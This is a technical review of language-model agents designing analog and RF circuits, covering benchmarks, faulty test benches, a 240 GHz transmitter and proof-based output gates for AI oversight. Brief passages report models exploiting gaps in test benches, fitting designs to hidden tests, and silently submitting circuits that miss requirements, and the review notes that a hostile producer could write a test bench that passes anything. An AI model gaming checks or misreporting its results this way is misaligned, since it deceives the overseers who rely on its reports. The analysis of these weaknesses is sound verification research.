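In another experiment, the developers separated the choice of topology from sizing by giving agents a reference design's topology with all dimensions and component values removed. DeepSeek V4 Pro's six-hour pass rate rose from 59.3 to 78.0 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 10 points at two hours but less than one point at six, so it apparently finds a workable topology on its own given enough time. General written advice on circuit design changed DeepSeek's six-hour results by only a few points in either direction.

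### A design that passed and then failed

One task is to design an amplifier that settles within 40 nanoseconds, has at most 300 µV of output noise, and meets other requirements. The settling and noise limits conflict because larger capacitors reduce the noise but take longer to charge.

In one six-hour run, GPT-5.6 Sol had a circuit that met every requirement after 182 minutes. It kept editing, and the version it submitted at 265 minutes had 317.7 µV of noise and failed. The agent had no access to the verifier's results, which would have shown that the earlier version passed. In another run, the same model had a working analog-to-digital converter after 16 minutes and spoiled it with later changes.

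Only 15 of the 990 runs with complete records passed at some point and then ended with a changed circuit that failed. An agent could prevent some of these failures by rerunning its own full set of tests after every edit and keeping the best version, as software engineers do. Showing the agent the verifier's results would also help, but the agent could then fit its design to the hidden tests.

### Outside the range of the device model

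GPT-5.6 Luna never solved the same amplifier task. After almost six hours, its last working circuit met only the power limit, and its static error was 11 percent, when the limit was 0.01 percent. In its final submission, it widened each of the two output transistors from 1 to 4 µm, with 10,000 copies of each in parallel, which is equivalent to a transistor 4 cm wide. The new dimensions were outside the transistor model's valid range, so the simulator found no resting point and the circuit failed every check.

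A factory fits its device models to measurements of transistors within certain ranges of size, voltage and temperature. Outside those ranges, the equations may still give an answer, but there is no reason to trust it. For example, with a threshold V_T of 0.5 V, the simple square law for the one-transistor amplifier, I = (k/2)(u − V_T)², correctly gives a current of 0.08 mA at an input u of 0.9 V. It gives the same current at 0.1 V because squaring removes the sign of u − V_T, but the real transistor would be almost completely off.

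Simulators avoid this mistake by using a different formula below the threshold, but any fitted formula can give a plausible wrong number outside its range. In Luna's case, the verifier rejected the circuit because the simulation failed. It would have accepted a wrong number that met the specification. An output gate should therefore reject any circuit whose dimensions or voltages fall outside the range for which the factory fitted its models. A formal proof needs the same restriction, because it relies on the same equations.

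Even within the valid range, a circuit that passes may be impractical to build. Many tasks set no limit on area or on the number of parallel transistors, so an agent can use thousands of them without penalty. In 35 of the 50 tasks, the agent may also use some ideal resistors, capacitors or inductors, which have exactly the value the agent chooses.

On a real chip, these values vary. One task asks for a filter with a center frequency between 1.8 and 2.2 MHz. Suppose an agent's design achieves exactly 2.0 MHz with ideal capacitors, and the frequency is inversely proportional to their capacitance. If the factory's capacitors came out 15 percent too large, which is within the range given in the GF180MCU design kit, the frequency would fall to 1.74 MHz, below the required range.

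The benchmark also leaves out layout, and with it the parasitics that can change a circuit's performance. Laying out a working netlist is itself a hard task. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra met all the acceptance criteria in 70.8 percent of attempts. Wong (2026) reports in *IC-Atlas* that when six agents had to go from a specification to a layout, 35.2 percent of their final analog submissions qualified.

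*Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* states that a pass means the circuit meets the listed electrical specifications, and that this is "not certifying a circuit for fabrication". The benchmark also excludes circuits whose simulations take more than about three minutes, while some industrial simulations run for days.

### Newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published results on these 50 design tasks for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. They would probably do better, judging by how quickly models have improved at analyzing circuits. In *Razavi-Bench*, Zhang, Toomey and Jang (2026) gave 73 models 50 questions written by the analog designer Behzad Razavi. The best score rose from 28.83 percent for models released in May 2024 to 98.33 percent by November 2026. Nearly 90 percent of this gain came before the full reference answers were public, so most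 of it can't be due to models training on those answers.

Many models still make mistakes when a circuit looks like a familiar one but works differently. In one question, two stacked transistors resemble a cascode, a standard arrangement for increasing gain, but the lower transistor is of the opposite type, so the circuit does something else. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the symbols were unclear but called the circuit a cascode anyway. Claude Fable 5.2 checked the direction of the symbol's arrow and answered correctly.

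Other hard questions concern behavior that the obvious analysis misses. When asked for the resistance at a ring oscillator's supply connection, most models analyzed the circuit at rest. But an oscillating ring is never at rest, and its resistance depends mainly on how often it charges its capacitances. Start-up proofs run into the same weakness of linear analysis.

These questions test understanding rather than design. Zhang and colleagues conclude that measuring further progress requires tasks in which agents simulate and revise circuits.

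### Moving a circuit to a lower supply voltage

Companies often need to move a working analog circuit to a new manufacturing process. *AnalogPortBench* (Rajabi, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 54 such tasks. In each task, the model received a circuit designed for an older process and had to adapt it to SKY130, with a supply voltage of 1.8 or 1.2 V. Replacing each transistor with the nearest equivalent solved only two of the tasks.

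The models tested by Rajabi and colleagues could not run a simulator, so their pass rates were much lower than those of the agents on the 50 design tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 93 percent of attempts on the simplest circuits at 1.8 V, but in at most 22 percent on more complex ones. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 56 percent of the feasible tasks when it was given simulation results and up to three attempts, compared with 30 percent when it made three independent attempts without feedback.

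A lower supply voltage makes design harder because each transistor in a stack needs a certain voltage across it to work. If each needs 0.2 V, a stack of five uses 1.0 V. That leaves 0.8 V for the output signal at a 1.8 V supply, but only 0.2 V at 1.2 V. For one stacked amplifier, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept the stack and resized the transistors, and the output could move by only about 0.23 V. Opus 5.5 identified the stack as unworkable and replaced it with a two-stage amplifier that met every limit.

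An output gate that compares netlists would have trouble with this solution, because the new amplifier has a different internal structure from the old one and state-by-state equivalence checkers such as Vera can fail on such pairs. Rajabi and colleagues instead simulated each answer against the specification, but only at the typical process corner and 27 °C, so a pass is weaker evidence than a pass from the verifier for the 50 design tasks.

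Four of the tasks were impossible. In one, a current source and a current sink had to carry equal currents over an output range of 1.06 V. Each needs some voltage to operate, so with a 1.2 V supply the range can't exceed 1.05 V for any circuit of that type. Opus 5.5 correctly said the task was infeasible in 10 or 11 of its 12 attempts at such tasks, depending on how much it reasoned. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only one or two, and often returned a circuit that didn't meet the requirement without mentioning it.

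Simulation shows when a circuit misses its limit, whatever the model claims. It can't confirm that a task is impossible, because that would require ruling out every possible circuit. Some models wrongly declared feasible tasks impossible, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 20 of its 150 attempts at such tasks. To check such a claim, a user needs either a mathematical argument, like the one about the source and sink voltages, or a working circuit that refutes the claim.

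### Training a model on simulation results

The agents on the 50 design tasks used simulation results to improve each design, but those results did not change the language model. Huang and colleagues used simulation results to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. They built 8,626 design tasks by combining 114 netlists with many specifications and operating loads.

The model proposes a topology, and software checks that the netlist is valid. Bayesian optimization then chooses the component sizes, and SPICE simulates the circuit to measure its performance. During training, the model receives a reward of −1 for an invalid netlist, 0 for a valid one that misses any specification, and 1 for a circuit that meets them all.

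After training, the model's first answer succeeded 71.4 percent of the time on five types of circuit, up from 27.4 percent. The best commercial model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded 55.5 percent of the time. With one chance to revise a failed design, the trained model succeeded 78.2 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 succeeded 70.4 percent. The circuits were small, with designs from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 averaging about four or five components.

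Giving the model partial credit for meeting some of the specifications lowered its first-answer success rate to 61.8 percent. This may have encouraged designs that met easy requirements, such as low power, but could never meet the rest.

The training reward and the final test results came from the same kind of simulation, so the model could have learned to exploit gaps in the test benches without this showing in the success rates. Huang and colleagues also tested five types of circuit excluded from training, but again by simulation. With one revision allowed, the success rate rose from 1.6 to 41.4 percent for active mixers, but only from 0 to 3.1 percent for one type of differential amplifier.

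## Test benches that pass faulty circuits

When a circuit is accepted or rejected based on simulation, the test bench determines which faults get through. The person or language model that writes the test bench may misread the specification, leave out a measurement or set the wrong limit. The simulator may not report even a simple wiring mistake.

### A divider that gives twice the right voltage

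*Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (Hedayati Pirouzan, 2026) uses a 5 V source and two 1 kΩ resistors to show that a faulty circuit can simulate without being flagged. In the correct netlist, the first resistor connects the source to a middle node, and the second connects the middle node to ground. The faulty netlist changes one entry, so that the second resistor connects to an otherwise unused node instead of ground. Ngspice runs both netlists without an error or warning, and gives a middle-node voltage of 2.50 V for the correct one and 5.00 V for the faulty one.

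Ohm's law explains both numbers. In the correct circuit, the resistors carry 5 V / 2 kΩ = 2.5 mA, so the first one drops 2.5 V. In the faulty circuit, the open end stops current from flowing through either resistor, so the first one drops 0 V and the middle node sits at 5 V. Ngspice correctly solved a netlist that describes the wrong circuit.

The ngspice manual requires at least two connections at almost every node, but the simulator did not enforce this rule here. Other simulators can catch the fault: Cadence's *PSpice User Guide* (2019) lists the warning "Less than 2 connections at node". People make this mistake too. In *CD4093B*, a post on a Texas Instruments support forum, a user reports that PSpice rejected a chip model downloaded from the company's site, apparently because three resistors had one end unconnected.

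A test bench that required an output between 2.4 and 2.6 V would catch the faulty divider in any simulator, but one that checked only that the output was at least 2.4 V, or only that the simulation finished, would accept it.

### Structural checks and simulation

Hedayati Pirouzan generated 150 circuits with gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old language model. Each circuit was checked for structural faults (a missing ground connection, loose pins or short-circuited sources), and Hedayati Pirouzan then tried to run each one in ngspice.

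| | Ran in ngspice | Did not run |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the structural check | 117 | 7 |
| Failed the structural check | 16 | 10 |

Of the 16 circuits that ran despite failing the structural check, 12 contained exactly the requested components, with one terminal connected to nothing.

Each check can catch faults that the other misses, because a circuit can have a wiring fault and still have solvable equations, or the reverse. In the faulty divider, Kirchhoff's current law at the open end requires the current through the second resistor to be zero. That fixes the voltage there at 5 V, so the equations have a unique solution and ngspice finds it. A node that joins two capacitors has two connections, so it passes the structural check. But DC analysis treats capacitors as open circuits, so no equation determines the node's voltage, and ngspice stops with the message "singular matrix". This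 was the recurring error among the seven circuits that passed the structural check but would not run. Checking that every node has a DC path to ground would catch it.

Repairing a circuit to pass the structural check can stop it from running in simulation. Hedayati Pirouzan's software sent structural violations back to the model for repair. In an experiment on 45 circuits, repair raised the number that passed the structural check from 18 to 38, but the number that ran rose only from 35 to 41, and the number with the right components from 30 to 32. In one case, the model added a resistor to a loose node, which satisfied the structural check but left a source short-circuited. Ngspice ran the original circuit but not the repaired one.

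All 150 circuits from a stronger model passed the structural check, so none had silent wiring faults of this kind. One still failed in ngspice, with the same error as the corresponding gpt-4o-mini circuit. The structural check missed the fault because it still counted connections instead of DC paths. Better models will make fewer wiring mistakes, but they won't correct faults in the checks.

The first version of the evaluation also rejected good circuits. It used ngspice to compute a DC operating point for every circuit, including relaxation oscillators, which are designed not to settle. After the software simulated the oscillators over time instead, the share of the stronger model's circuits that ran rose from 94.0 to 99.3 percent.

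Passing both checks says little about function. Neither one would notice an amplifier that doesn't amplify.

### Writing a test bench from a datasheet

To test a circuit's function, someone has to turn its specification into stimuli, measurements and limits. *AnalogVerifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this for industrial datasheets of 8 to 32 pages. A language model extracts the pins, electrical limits and equations, then lists the tests to run. Conventional software does two jobs that language models do unreliably.

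The first job is to decide when to switch on each input. The language model labels each pin as power, bias, control or signal. The software then builds a graph in which power comes before bias, bias before control, and control before signals, with a waiting time δ on each link. A pin p starts at

σ(p) = max(σ(q) + δ_qp),

where the maximum runs over every pin q that must come before it. Suppose the bias must wait 10 µs after the power, the control pin 5 µs after the bias, and the signal 2 µs after the control pin. The signal then starts at 17 µs. If the datasheet also requires it to wait 20 µs after the power, it starts at 20 µs. If the requirements form a loop, the software reports that no valid order exists.

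The second job is to calculate the pass limits. The language model writes a formula, and the algebra program SymPy evaluates it over the allowed range of each parameter. For a divider, the formula is V_out = V_in·R₂/(R₁ + R₂). With a 5 V input and two 1 kΩ resistors that may each be off by 1 percent, the output can range from 2.475 to 2.525 V.

Liu and colleagues define the limits as these exact extremes but say that the software uses interval arithmetic. Plain interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of R₂ as independent, which gives a wider range of 2.45 to 2.55 V. The extra width is safe in a reachability proof, where it can only make the proof fail, but in a pass limit it lets more faulty circuits through.

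The language model then assembles the test bench, and ngspice runs it. A repair loop handles failures for up to five rounds:

- **Syntax errors.** The language model rewrites the code.
- **No convergence.** The software lengthens the waiting times by half and recalculates the schedule.
- **A missed limit.** If the limit came from the symbolic calculation, the software reports a fault in the circuit. Otherwise, it derives the limit again.

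The loop ends as soon as the simulation passes, so it has no step that could detect a test bench that passes a faulty circuit.

### What the pass rate counts

Liu and colleagues report a "functional pass rate" of 82.3 to 100 percent on five industrial circuits. This is the share of generated test benches that have valid syntax, run in SPICE and produce "semantically correct measurements". The rate does not measure how many faulty circuits the test benches catch, and they report no tests on deliberately faulty circuits.

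By the same measure, language models that wrote test benches directly from the datasheet, with three examples to follow, scored at most 9.1 percent. The full system without its repair loop scored 28.8 to 90.0 percent. The symbolic parts also raised the pass rate. For an amplifier, it fell from 92.3 to 53.8 percent when a language model replaced SymPy, and to 61.5 percent when one did the scheduling instead.

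The next table gives the results for GPT-5.1, which had both the highest and the lowest pass rates of the three models tested. Human annotators listed the tests each datasheet required. The first column of figures shows how many of these tests the system found, and the second shows how many of the system's own testable tasks matched the list.

| Circuit | Listed tests found | Own tests that matched | Pass rate without repair | Pass rate with repair |
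|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | 62.5% | 52.6% | 30.4% | 91.3% |
| DC-DC converter | 69.4% | 54.3% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Comparator | 47.6% | 46.5% | 61.4% | 95.5% |
| Ring oscillator | 16.1% | 22.7% | 40.7% | 92.6% |
| Single-to-differential converter | 43.8% | 36.8% | 42.7% | 82.3% |

For the ring oscillator, more than nine in ten test benches passed, but the system missed five-sixths of the tests on the list. A fault that only the missing tests would reveal goes undetected no matter how well the other tests work. Claude Haiku 4.5 found every listed test for the same circuit, though only 42 percent of its tests matched the list. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably read the datasheets better.

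### What still depends on reading the document

The order of the stimuli is guaranteed to be correct only if the language model labeled each pin correctly. The arithmetic is exact, but the model chooses the formula, and the software accepts any formula whose variables all appear among the extracted parameters and pins. It therefore accepts V_in·R₁/(R₁ + R₂) even when R₂ belongs in the numerator. With 5 V, R₁ = 1 kΩ and R₂ = 2 kΩ, that formula gives 1.67 V instead of 3.33 V.

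The appendices of *AnalogVerifier* contain several errors of this sort. For the DC-DC converter, the software ran 581 consistency checks between its stages, and 67 failed. Most of the failures came from tests that named a pin the datasheet doesn't list.

One printed test bench is supposed to check this converter's feedback voltage. The converter lowers its supply voltage by switching current through an external inductor, but the test bench has no inductor, and the switching pin connects to nothing outside the chip. The upper resistor of the feedback divider has both ends on the feedback pin, so it carries no current. A 0.6 V reference source also connects to nothing, and its value doesn't match the 788 to 812 mV that the system extracted for some versions of the chip. A structural check that counted connections would flag the switching pin and the reference but miss the resistor, because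 the feedback pin has other connections.

In another example, a chip dissipates 0.6 W through a thermal resistance of 130 °C/W at an ambient temperature of 85 °C. It reaches 85 + 0.6 × 130 = 163 °C, which is 13 °C above its limit. The printed pass condition requires the temperature to be between 160 and 166 °C and the limit to be exceeded. This is a reasonable test of the calculation, but an output gate that used it would accept the overheating chip and reject a cooler one.

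These examples may be worse than average, but they show that a test can fail to measure what it should even when the arithmetic is exact and the switching order is valid.

### The same mistake in the design and the test

If a design and its test bench contain different mistakes, the simulation usually fails and someone looks for the cause. *VHDLSuite* (2026) describes a case in which one language model wrote both a digital design and its test bench. The design was correct, but the test bench kept rejecting it because of a wrong constant, which the third round of repairs corrected.

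A mistake shared by the circuit and its test bench is harder to notice. Suppose a specification requires a voltage gain of 20, meaning a factor of 20, and a language model reads this as 20 dB, which is a factor of 10. It designs an amplifier with a gain of 11 and writes a test that requires at least 10, so the amplifier passes. A second author who read the specification correctly would have set the limit at 20 and rejected the amplifier.

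If two authors each independently misread 5 percent of requirements, they would both misread only 0.25 percent of them, and not always in the same way. A single model that writes both the design and the test will probably repeat most of its misreadings, so the rate of undetected errors could stay close to 5 percent. The rate for two different models is probably in between, because they learned from much the same text.

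Having separate authors write the design and the test bench can't resolve an unclear specification. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) reports a digital task whose specification had two faithful readings, so an audit for faithfulness could not detect the problem. In three other tasks, the benchmark's test bench contradicted the specification, so no faithful design could pass. For analog circuits, *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) advises designers to state the measurement conditions along with each limit, because agents take conditions literally. It also warns them not to accept an agent's "pass" without checking it.

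Whoever writes the test should also avoid inferring the required behavior from the design. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) use a language model to look for errors in digital circuits that have passed all their tests. The model reads the specification and the recorded signals but never the design's code, which makes it less likely to accept a bug as intended behavior. In analog design, Huang and colleagues hand-wrote the test bench templates for their trained model and had circuit experts review them.

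The test bench used to decide whether to accept a circuit must come from someone other than the circuit's producer, even if the producer reads specifications perfectly. A hostile producer can write a test bench that passes any circuit, including a faulty one.

### Testing the test bench

Engineers can measure a test bench's quality by inserting known faults into a working design and counting how many the test bench catches. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues inserted 564 bugs into four blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source chip design with mature test benches. Sixty-eight of the bugs visibly changed the circuit's behavior during the tests, yet the faulty designs passed every test. One test bench discards any pulse whose period differs from the expected value, so it can never report a wrong period. The researchers' language-model checker detected the effects of 55 of the 68 bugs. For 41 of these,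 a formal tool confirmed the finding by proving that the original design had a required property that the faulty one lacked.

Less mature test benches can be far worse. *NotSoTiny* (2025) examined the test benches supplied with a collection of digital projects and found that they passed 95 to 97 percent of the machine-written code that had valid syntax.

A test bench can catch every inserted fault and still be wrong. In *DVBench* (2026), one machine-written test bench caught all ten inserted faults even though its model of the correct behavior was wrong, so it could also reject a good design.

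The same method works for analog test benches, and Hedrich and colleagues used a version of it to study manufacturing defects. An engineer could disconnect each resistor in turn, swap an amplifier's inputs or make a transistor too narrow, then rerun the simulations. One useful fault would be a slowly growing oscillation, because *LOADBench* warns that its short time-domain simulations may miss unwanted behavior.

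Missed faults are harder to interpret in analog design than in digital design. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues used equivalence checking to discard changes that had no effect on a circuit's behavior. Almost any change to an analog circuit has some effect, so someone has to decide how large an effect counts as a fault. A transistor that is 1 percent too narrow may be harmless, while one 30 percent too narrow may ruin the circuit. If the specification doesn't set this threshold, a missed fault could mean either that the test bench is weak or that the change is harmless.

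## A 240 GHz transmitter designed with a language model

A netlist records which components a wire joins but not how long the wire is. For most circuits, that information and a correction for parasitics are enough to judge a design. At very high radio frequencies, the length and shape of each wire change the signal so much that engineers can't judge a circuit without its layout.

In *TACS-RF*, Liang and Nagulu (2026) used a language-model agent to design a transmitter for 240 to 251 GHz, about a hundred times the frequency of ordinary Wi-Fi. Its possible uses include precise radar and identifying gases. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and controlled commercial design programs through scripts and the command line.

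### How the transmitter works

The transmitter uses a 90 nm silicon-germanium process whose transistors stop amplifying power at about 350 GHz. Below that limit, the available power gain falls roughly with the square of frequency. It is about (350/120)², or 8.5, at 120 GHz but only (350/240)², or 2.1, at 240 GHz, so the circuit amplifies its signal at 120 GHz and doubles the frequency at the end.

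An oscillator running at about 60 GHz produces the signal. Its two halves swing in opposite directions, so at the point where they meet, the 60 GHz components cancel and a component at twice the frequency remains. Two driver stages amplify this 120 GHz signal. A doubler then uses the same kind of cancellation to produce a 240 GHz signal, which goes to an on-chip bow-tie antenna. Between the stages, small transformers made of metal loops match each output to the next input so that little power reflects back.

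Radio engineers state power in dBm, which is decibels relative to one milliwatt. In simulation, the oscillator delivers −1.5 dBm (0.7 mW) and the doubler needs 2.9 dBm (2 mW). The drivers can supply up to 8.5 dBm (7 mW), which leaves 5.6 dB for losses between the stages.

### What the agent and the human did

| Stage | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Measured simulated transistors, analyzed the example transformers, chose the architecture | Supplied specifications, earlier publications and example transformer layouts |
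| Schematic | Sized each block, wrote test benches, designed idealized matching networks | Approved the blocks, then the full schematic |
| Layout | Extracted parasitics, designed the transformers, adjusted the circuit to suit them | Supplied the transistor layouts, approved the result |
| Completion | Checked transistor voltages against safe limits, designed the antenna | Would assemble the full chip layout |

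Liang and Nagulu report that the work took less than a week, compared with two to three months for a similar manual design. One of the publications supplied to the agent gave it a good starting point, because it described a transmitter with the same type of oscillator, an amplifier and a doubler. The agent also wrote the test benches for its own blocks, so the human approvals were the main protection against a mistake made in both a block and its test bench.

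### Simulated results

The simulated transmitter delivers 5.1 to 6.3 dBm (3.2 to 4.3 mW) and consumes 361 mW, so at best it converts about 1.2 percent of its supply power into signal. Its phase noise, which measures random variation in the timing of the wave, is between −80 and −88 dBc/Hz at 1 MHz from the carrier. The noise power in a 1 Hz band at that offset is therefore 80 to 88 dB below the signal power.

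Liang and Nagulu compare these figures with those of the two earlier circuits they had given the agent. One delivers 1 to 2 dBm from 0.29 W and the other 5.4 to 7.2 dBm from 0.38 W. The comparison marks only the new transmitter's results as simulated. Liang and Nagulu report no manufactured or measured chip, and they say the complete layout still has to be assembled.

The simulations include parasitics from the transistor layouts and field solutions for the transformers, which makes them much stronger evidence than simulations of the schematic alone. But the paper gives no results for process corners, temperature or mismatch.

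### When a wire becomes a component

The wavelength of a 240 GHz signal in a vacuum is

λ = c/f = (3 × 10⁸ m/s)/(240 × 10⁹ Hz) = 1.25 mm.

The silicon dioxide around a chip's wires has a relative permittivity of about 4, which halves the speed of a 240 GHz signal and shortens its wavelength to about 0.62 mm. A 50 µm wire is 8 percent of that wavelength, so the signal at its far end lags by 29 degrees. Circuit simulators use a form of Kirchhoff's laws that neglects this lag.

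If a layout contains a leftover side branch a quarter of a wavelength long, about 156 µm at 240 GHz, with nothing connected at its far end, the branch acts almost like a short circuit to ground at that frequency, although it carries no steady current. A wave that enters the branch reflects at the open end and returns half a cycle late, so it cancels the incoming signal.

Layout-versus-schematic software checks a layout's connections against the netlist. The leftover branch would pass this check because it connects only to the right node.

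Shorter wires also affect the circuit at 240 GHz. A parasitic capacitance of 10 femtofarads has an impedance of 16 MΩ at 1 MHz but only 66 Ω at 240 GHz. A 10 µm wire has an inductance of very roughly 10 picohenries, which adds 15 Ω at 240 GHz. Liang and Nagulu describe extracting resistance and capacitance from the transistor layouts, but not inductance, so the extraction probably leaves out some of this effect.

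Small errors in these values can move a radio circuit out of its band. An oscillator's frequency is proportional to 1/√(LC), so if all its capacitance were 5 percent higher than simulated, the frequency would fall by 2.4 percent, and the transmitter would cover 234 to 245 GHz instead of 240 to 251. If the capacitance were 15 percent higher, which is within the variation of GF180MCU capacitors, the transmitter's whole range would lie below 240 GHz.

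### What a field solver assumes

Engineers work out how a wire or transformer behaves at these frequencies by solving Maxwell's equations for its shape. The result is usually a set of S-parameters, which give the fraction of a wave entering at one port that emerges at another or reflects back. A circuit simulator can then use the S-parameters in place of an ideal component.

*K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a solution needs besides the layout: port excitations, material models, boundary conditions and meshing rules. The ports are idealized places where signals enter. The boundary conditions make the edges of a finite box behave like its surroundings, such as the open space around an antenna. The mesh divides the structure into small cells, and the solver approximates the field or current in each cell with a simple formula.

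Engineers test the mesh by refining it until the answer stops changing much. This is good evidence but doesn't bound the error. If the last refinement moved a resonance by 0.5 GHz and each further one would move it half as far as the one before, the remaining shifts would add up to another 0.5 GHz. They would add up to 4.5 GHz if each were 90 percent as large as the one before.

A finer mesh also can't correct a wrong material value. If the oxide's permittivity is 4.2 and the solver uses 4.0, a resonance that depends on it will be about 2.4 percent lower on the chip than in the solution.

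Engineers can also run a second solver that uses a different method. Ansys HFSS calculates fields in small volumes, while Cadence EMX calculates currents in metal embedded in flat layers. Their numerical errors differ, so agreement between them is evidence that both errors are small. But both normally use layer thicknesses and permittivities from the same factory data, so a mistake there would affect them equally. Liang and Nagulu used EMX for the transformers and HFSS for the antenna, and do not report solving any structure with both.

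Field solutions are slow, and they took up most of the time in the transmitter project. Many researchers therefore train a neural network to predict the solver's output, then use the faster network to search for layouts. Saha and colleagues show the risk of this with one of their layouts, in which adding a single small square of metal substantially changed the transmitted signal. A network that interpolates between its training examples can miss such a jump, and an optimizer can then settle on a layout that works only in the network's predictions.

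Saha and colleagues' own method keeps the solver in the search. A generative model proposes a group of layouts, the solver calculates each one's response, and the program compares these responses to estimate which changes will bring the response closer to the target. They call the solver "the final guarantee of correctness". It protects against errors in the generative model, but still relies on assumed material values and boundaries.

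### Machine-designed radio circuits that were built

Measuring a manufactured circuit tests all these assumptions together. Engineers often measure simple test structures first and adjust the solver's material values until its predictions match. They then have reason to trust the solver for similar structures at similar frequencies.

In *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), Karahan, Liu and Sengupta at Princeton used a neural network to design an amplifier's output network. This approach, called inverse design, starts from the desired response and searches for a metal pattern that produces it, without using a standard shape as a template. The amplifier delivers 16.7 to 19.5 dBm (47 to 89 mW) between 30 and 94 GHz. In 2024 the Princeton group published a more general version of the method in *Nature Communications*, and Liang and Nagulu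 cite that paper as a forerunner of their own work.

A circuit's performance alone doesn't show how accurate the prediction was. Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) plotted simulation and measurement together for a low-pass filter on a circuit board in *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization*. The filter is a 13 by 13 grid of squares, each either metal or empty, which allows about 7 × 10⁵⁰ patterns. They trained a network on 100,000 simulated patterns, plus rotated and mirrored copies, and a genetic algorithm used the network to choose the design.

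The finished filter passes signals up to 7 GHz with a loss below 0.36 dB, so at least 92 percent of the power gets through. Above 9.5 GHz it blocks more than 99 percent of the power. Zhou and colleagues call the agreement between simulation and measurement excellent but give no figure for the difference.

They also moved a small optical probe over the filter to map its electric field. At frequencies the filter passes, the field followed a continuous metal path from input to output, much as it would along an ordinary transmission line. Near the cut-off, standing waves appeared, and at 10 GHz the field stayed close to the input. Such a map helps an engineer understand a machine-generated pattern, and could show that a filter works for an unexpected reason.

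This success is only weak evidence for the 240 GHz transmitter. The filter contains no transistors, and its wavelengths are more than 30 times as long as the transmitter's. Standard laboratory equipment measures transistors up to about 110 GHz, so a transistor model may rely on extrapolation at 240 GHz. The oscillator and doubler also depend on how transistors respond to large signals, which S-parameters do not describe.

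Manufacturing errors may be less of a problem than the single-square experiment suggests. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* reports that inverse-designed devices perform well despite small manufacturing variations. A whole square of added metal is a much larger change than a slightly misplaced edge, so both results could be right.

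In *AMS-IO-Bench and AMS-IO-Agent*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent design an input/output ring, the frame of connections around a chip's edge, and validated it on a chip manufactured in a 28 nm process. They believe this was the first reported mixed-signal chip to use an agent's output directly for a substantial part of the design. However, connecting a ring correctly is a very different problem from generating power at 240 GHz.

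Measured chips are a small sample. If ten chips all work, an engineer can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 26 percent of such chips fail, and chips from one wafer may not represent the next wafer well. At 240 GHz the measurement also depends on a model, because the probes and contact pads affect the signal. Engineers estimate this effect by measuring reference structures of known shape, then subtract it.

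### Success rates for finished layouts

The transmitter is a single project with a human at several checkpoints. *IC-Atlas*, the benchmark by Wong, gives agents 24 digital and 9 analog tasks that start from a specification and end with a layout. Separate evaluators run functional tests and physical checks on each submission. They also analyze the timing and power of digital layouts and simulate analog layouts with extracted parasitics.

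In 396 runs of six agents, 25.0 percent of the final digital submissions qualified, compared with 35.2 percent of the analog ones. If every agent attempted every task twice, these rates correspond to 72 of 288 digital runs and 38 of 108 analog runs.

The higher analog rate is not enough to conclude that analog design is easier for agents or that analog checks work better. Each analog task would account for 12 of the 108 runs, or 11 percentage points. Replacing one task that every agent failed with one that every agent solved would therefore change the analog rate by more than the gap between the two rates. Other task sets also give very different results. The best agent scored 16.6 percent on a chip-design benchmark described in The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

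A pass rate also depends on both the quality of the designs and the strictness of the check. Suppose a digital check accepts 25 of 100 submissions, all of them sound, while an analog check accepts 35 of 100, including 5 with faults it missed. The analog rate is higher even though the analog check is weaker. A perfect analog check could also produce a 35 percent pass rate if the tasks were easier.

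*IC-Atlas* also doesn't compare proof with simulation, since Wong describes the digital checks as functional tests, not equivalence proofs. Some failures had little to do with proof or simulation. Agents lost working designs while trying to improve them, as some did on the fifty schematic-level tasks, and had trouble repairing faults that the tools had already diagnosed.

Engineers could measure the strength of the checks by inserting faults, as they can for a test bench, or by manufacturing the qualifying designs and counting the failures. Even if all 38 analog designs worked, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 8 percent. The real uncertainty would be larger, because the designs come from at most nine tasks and so are not independent.

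## What proof-based output gates for AI require

A proof-based output gate would let people use an AI system without trusting it. The AI would have to supply a proof with each program, design or action, and a simple checker would reject anything without a valid one. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed this for powerful AI in general, including the chips it runs on.

Proof-based output gates rely on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath written in only about 300 lines of Python. In their scheme, an AI may write a program and its proof but never the checker. People keep control of the specification and need to understand only it and the checker, not the proof. Computers would not run programs that lacked a proof. Drones and DNA synthesizers would contain secure hardware that checks each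 action against formal rules before the device carries it out.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that anything less than a proof is unsafe. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate the property, which a capable adversary may find. This argument doesn't apply directly to an analog circuit, whose voltages can take infinitely many values.

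### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide a safety guarantee into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, either with certainty or with a bound on the probability of failure.

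Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of providing each part by how much safety they would give if they worked. Analog design has a counterpart for every part, and the next table shows roughly where each counterpart would fall in these rankings.

| Part | Counterpart in analog design | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | Device models fitted to measurements | 3: models audited by human experts |
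| Specification (0–7) | Limits on measured quantities | 3: hand-written requirements for limited properties |
| Verifier (0–10) | Simulation at chosen corners | 2: a standard set of tests |
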